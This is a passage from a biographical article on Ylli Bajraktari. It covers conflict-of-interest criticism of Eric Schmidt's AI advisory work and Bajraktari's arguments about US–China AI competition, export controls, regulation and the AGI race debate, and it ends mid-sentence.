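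CNBC and the technology site Protocol published investigations that October, and in December Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts (2022) raised them in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. NSCAI had recommended doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Schmidt and his business partners had meanwhile invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Warren called this a clear conflict of interest.

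She gave three examples. Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had chosen for contracts worth up to $950 million. The firm had also invested in Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA while Schmidt chaired NSCAI. And Schmidt had put his own money into Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed this investment to the government, but the public did not learn of it in connection with his advisory work until 2022.

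The $950 million figure is a ceiling, and a company may receive far less. Northrop reported that Rebellion had received a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021.

Warren asked Austin ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waiver from the ethics rules and whether the Pentagon had told any board member to sell investments or withdraw from a discussion. The rule she cited bars advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. That clearly covers a decision on one company's contract, but it less easily covers advice to double research spending across a whole field, even if the adviser stands to gain. This may be why the critics found it easier to show a conflict of interest than a breach of the rules.

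The Tech Transparency Project extended the argument to the CHIPS Act. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in chip companies including Nvidia, Micron and TSMC. Less than three weeks after Biden signed the law, a company that Schmidt chaired joined a $4 million investment in a semiconductor start-up. Schmidt had also given early money to America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund that hoped to work with government. Its board included Flournoy and H.R. McMaster, Bajraktari's former boss in the White House. The fund replied that it had not applied for or received any CHIPS money.

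*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, also from the Tech Transparency Project, contrasts Schmidt's public warnings about Chinese AI with a $17 million investment his private foundation made in 2019, while he was giving those warnings as NSCAI's chair. The group presented the investment as part of his ties to China's AI industry. If anything, the investment weakens the idea that his investments explain his views on China, because a harder American line could have hurt it.

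### The replies, and what concerns Bajraktari

Schmidt's spokespeople have answered that he volunteered his time under presidents of both parties and met every disclosure requirement. Robert Atkinson, a think tank president who had advised SCSP, pointed out that Schmidt could have spent the money on a yacht. An SCSP spokesperson told Northrop that NSCAI's commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies or contracts and would withdraw from a discussion if they saw a conflict. The spokesperson also said that Congress and the executive branch make the final decisions.

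Northrop found no evidence that the government gave special treatment to any company Schmidt had invested in, which is an important point in his favour. But SCSP's reply dealt with contracts, while the stronger complaint is about general advice to spend more on technology. The reply also described practice at NSCAI, and withdrawing from a discussion is a much weaker safeguard at SCSP, which Schmidt chairs and his foundation funds.

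There is far less evidence about Bajraktari. Warren's letter and the CHIPS investigation do not mention him. Winters names him only as one of the people who formed SCSP, and neither Winters nor Northrop suggests that he owned shares in the companies concerned. He does have a reason to avoid recommendations that Schmidt would dislike, since Schmidt hired him and funds his organisation. None of these critics identifies a recommendation that he changed for Schmidt's benefit.

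Winters did object to one piece of SCSP's output under Bajraktari's leadership, an early blog post that attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (the fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". That position suited technology investors. But a year later SCSP published its memo on options for governing AI, so the post doesn't represent all its work on the subject.

### Present position and honours

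The Special Competitive Studies Project listed Bajraktari as president and chief executive in July 2026. By mid-October 2026 he had congratulated President Shiroka-Pula and planned to bring a delegation of about 60 young leaders to Kosovo, according to 24 Orë's *Shqiptaro-amerikani, Yll Bajraktari që shërbeu në administratën Trump uron presidenten Shiroka-Pula*.

His best-documented honour since 2021 also comes from Kosovo, where RIT Kosovo invited him to give its commencement speech in May 2023. His SCSP biography lists no outside boards or fellowships, and the only award it mentions is the civilian medal from his Pentagon career.

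## What he has argued about AI and China since 2021

As head of SCSP, Bajraktari has argued since at least 2023 that technology now decides how powerful a country is, and that whichever country leads in AI will set the rules for the rest of the world. He regards 2025 to 2030 as the decisive period, and therefore wants the US government to work much more closely with companies, universities and allies.

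### Innovation power

Bajraktari did not always emphasize China. In April 2023 he discussed the rivalry with China in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, and called for faster transatlantic cooperation on new technology. In a speech in Kosovo the next month, he compared AI with fire, agriculture and electricity and said the world would be "unrecognizable by 2030", but he did not mention China.

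That autumn he presented a full program to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer convened. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* defines "innovation power", a term he elsewhere credits to Schmidt, as "the ability to invent, adopt, and integrate new technologies". By this definition, a country that invents the best AI can still fall behind if its companies, schools and armed forces are slow to use it.

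Much of what he asked Congress for came from NSCAI, including $32 billion for non-defense AI research and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers and students. He also wanted more visas for skilled foreigners, a commission on automation and jobs, and a White House technology council under the vice president. All these measures would strengthen the United States at home rather than restrict China.

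In the same statement he called himself SCSP's co-founder and wrote that he and Schmidt had set it up at Henry Kissinger's urging.

### The case in 2024

By 2024 Bajraktari's argument centered on China. In June he presented a new SCSP report at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He said SCSP had modeled it on NSC-68, the secret early Cold War paper in which the US official Paul Nitze set out how to compete with the Soviet Union.

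Bajraktari gave his most complete spoken version of the case in the transcript of CFR's *A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation* (2024). He argued that military, economic and soft power were no longer enough without innovation power. He said the United States had to lead in AI, chips, advanced networks, energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, and then use those technologies with its allies against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which SCSP calls the "axis of disruptors".

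His main evidence that the leader sets the rules is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. China subsidised Huawei's equipment, and much of the world bought it before Washington reacted. He said on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that SCSP's phrase for this is to "get 5G'd". The example shows that a supplier can win a lasting position before its rivals respond. It fits AI less well, because a customer can switch to another model far more easily than it can replace a phone network, though chips and data centres are a closer match.

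Bajraktari based the 2025–2030 period largely on China's timetable, which includes a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and also cited China's ambitions toward Taiwan. A target date is good evidence of what a government wants, but it doesn't show that the contest will end on that date, or that the winner will keep its lead for the rest of the century, as he has suggested.

Bajraktari calls for cooperation between government and business because private companies now lead innovation, as government laboratories did during the Cold War. He told the Washington AI Network that the Communist Party in China could obtain any company's algorithm "within a minute", but he did not want the United States to copy that system.

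He proposed instead that the government buy advanced chips for universities, including chips that export controls prevent American companies from selling to China. The companies would not lose the sales, and academics could build AI models and test them for safety.

### The "AI presidency"

The phrase "AI presidency" comes from *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored interview that appeared with Foreign Affairs, apparently in late 2024. The magazine's editors had no part in it. The interview is reliable evidence of what Bajraktari wanted to say, but no journalist was there to challenge him.

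In an AI presidency, the president personally leads a national approach to AI that covers the economy and society as well as defense. A year earlier, Bajraktari had proposed giving the central role to a council under the vice president. He now wanted the country to reorganize as it had during the Cold War and after the September 11 attacks. He considered this urgent because the "first sparks of the impact of artificial general intelligence" would probably come during the next presidency. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

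At the CFR event, the moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked Bajraktari whether he worried most about a Chinese lead in quantum computing, a Chinese breakthrough in fusion energy or a Chinese takeover of Taiwan. Bajraktari said all three worried him, but that his biggest concern was probably "China getting ahead in AGI".

He was confident that the policy would outlast any one administration because both parties agreed on it. As evidence, he told the CFR audience that NSCAI had been "able to pass fifty-five pieces of legislation", and he counted the CHIPS Act as part of that effort. The figure comes from him, and the research part of the CHIPS Act began as Schumer's plan.

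### What he says about risks and regulation

Bajraktari talks more about disinformation than about any other danger from AI. In March 2024 he warned that hostile states had a "once in a lifetime opportunity" to disrupt that year's elections, and he did not expect American defenses to be "bulletproof". He praised Taiwan for teaching voters to recognize fakes. He also supported technical standards that show whether a person or a machine made an image.

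Bajraktari also wanted the United States to ban TikTok or force its Chinese owner to sell it, citing national security and China's ban on American platforms. Before NATO's 2024 summit, he wrote *Cognitive warfare is NATO's new battlefield*, an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent. In it he urged member states to prevent "cognitive warfare", by which he meant authoritarian governments' use of technology to manipulate public opinion.

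He told the Washington AI Network that electricity had eliminated the jobs of New York's street lamplighters within about five years. He expects AI to change the labour market on a similar scale. He proposed retraining and the commission on automation as remedies, but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

He is more optimistic about AI in war. He was "100 percent" sure it would make American troops safer, because machines could take their place at the front. He said people would work alongside AI systems for about three years, and after that the systems would probably take the lead while people set their priorities. He did not discuss what would happen if the systems got those priorities wrong. A limited search found no statement by him on loss of control, alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), superintelligence or a pause in development.

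Bajraktari told the Senate that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own sectors and focus on the uses with the largest consequences, good or bad. In the longer term, he said, a central authority could handle problems that cut across sectors.

At the CFR event he welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI and said Congress should legislate next. An investor asked about SB 1047, a California bill that she thought would hurt open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt). He said he had not read the bill. He added that shutting down open source entirely was "probably a bridge too far", but that the government had to reduce the risk. He also said he had just read that China owed much of its progress to open-source models.

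### "Neck and neck"

In May 2025 SCSP and the intelligence company Strider Technologies published a report that counted more than 250 AI data centres China had built or announced by mid-2024. The total overstates how much computing power was in use because it includes projects that had been announced but not built. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) quotes Bajraktari as telling defense reporters that whoever came first would "set the rules of the road for the rest of the world".

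The recommendations went further than his 2023 program, aiming to slow China down as well as speed America up. SCSP and Strider wanted to restrict developers of AI infrastructure with security uses, exploit China's dependence on foreign software, and work with other countries to monitor and counter its expansion abroad. Bajraktari had already defended export controls in 2024, arguing that they would give the United States "some space to run faster".

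Bajraktari made his most recent statements at a Harvard forum on October 5, 2026, alongside Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor. He agreed with Sullivan that the United States was still ahead in the most advanced models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

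He argued that China's AI exports fit a longer pattern in which Chinese companies obtain a technology, by theft if necessary, build it at home on a large scale and sell it cheaply around the world. He gave 5G, drones and solar panels as examples and said, "Industry after industry has been crushed because of the Chinese playbook." In his view, China was now doing the same with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

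The comparison may not hold for the strongest models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China will not keep its most powerful systems freely downloadable. If so, cheap Chinese AI could still spread widely, but it would not include the country's best models.

Bajraktari responded to the playbook by calling for more "aggressive" work with allies on "some kind of a common technology stack", meaning a shared set of chips, networks and software. This proposal is a more practical version of the old argument about 5G. At CFR, he had admitted that the United States had no 5G system of its own to offer and would need Scandinavian or Japanese partners.

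### The objection to a race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea that anyone can win such a contest. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Tegmark (2024) replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". He warns that people would be unable to control a system that thinks better than they do, so the country that built it first would gain nothing.

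Bajraktari responds to such objections by saying that China is racing anyway. At CFR, Thompson, Nitze's grandson, reminded him that critics blame NSC-68 for helping to create the Cold War. Bajraktari answered that China had announced its ambitions years earlier and that the United States was only correcting its course. He made the same point in May 2025, saying that the Chinese also see a "zero-sum game" and would never accept second place.

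That is a serious argument against the United States stopping alone, but it does not resolve Tegmark's concern, because a system that nobody can control would threaten the winner too. An agreement between the two countries might meet both concerns, but Bajraktari doubts that talks would achieve much. He told the CFR audience that China had broken its promises on hacking and intellectual property theft. He also asked how American officials could negotiate over a technology that private companies own, and said he saw no clear objective for talks.

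Thompson pointed out that Nitze himself spent his later career negotiating arms deals with Moscow. More recently, Singer (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. A model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou, so each government has its own reason to act. Bajraktari's doubts therefore apply much more strongly to a sweeping treaty than to narrow arrangements of this sort.

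Sullivan raised the issue at Harvard too, warning of a "race to the bottom" in which neither side takes the steps needed for safety. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he expected some diplomacy eventually. The Harvard Crimson reports no response from Bajraktari to the safety warning.

### Two claims against later evidence

On January 22, 2025, Bajraktari said that the United States had clear advantages in AI but that China was "rapidly catching up", according to an Improve the News Foundation page that doesn't give the occasion. That month, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley with a model that rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026).

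China had clearly gained ground by then, but the gap does not seem to have narrowed much since. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind, and in October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead at about six months. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from public benchmarks and the second is one former official's judgment. Still, it suggests that Chinese models have improved about as fast as American ones without catching up, so "neck and neck" sounds too strong.

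Some people in China's own AI industry are cautious. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 percent, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

Computing capacity is China's main weakness. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, describes China as catching up in models and infrastructure but short of computing power because of export controls. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. If he is right, the American advantage depends heavily on how well Washington enforces its controls.

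Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks Americans pay too much attention to the race for computing power and AGI. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, he said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to that race. But in *China is running multiple AI races*, which Brookings published that March, he argued that Chinese companies are competing in other ways, through efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products.

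This partly supports Bajraktari, whose definition of innovation power gives adoption and integration the same weight as invention. It also suggests that he was wrong to single out AGI as the greatest worry, since China could gain a great deal from AI without being the first to reach AGI.

His forecast about AGI is harder to score. He predicted only the "first sparks" of its impact, not the arrival of AGI itself, during the presidential term that began in January 2025, and he offered no test for them. Microsoft researchers had already put "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in the title of a 2023 paper about the model GPT-4. The forecast is worded so loosely that it has probably come true already, with half the term left. By October 2026 a former National Security Advisor was publicly discussing whether the United States and China could agree to pace the most advanced AI, and explaining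 to students why Americans feared for their jobs.
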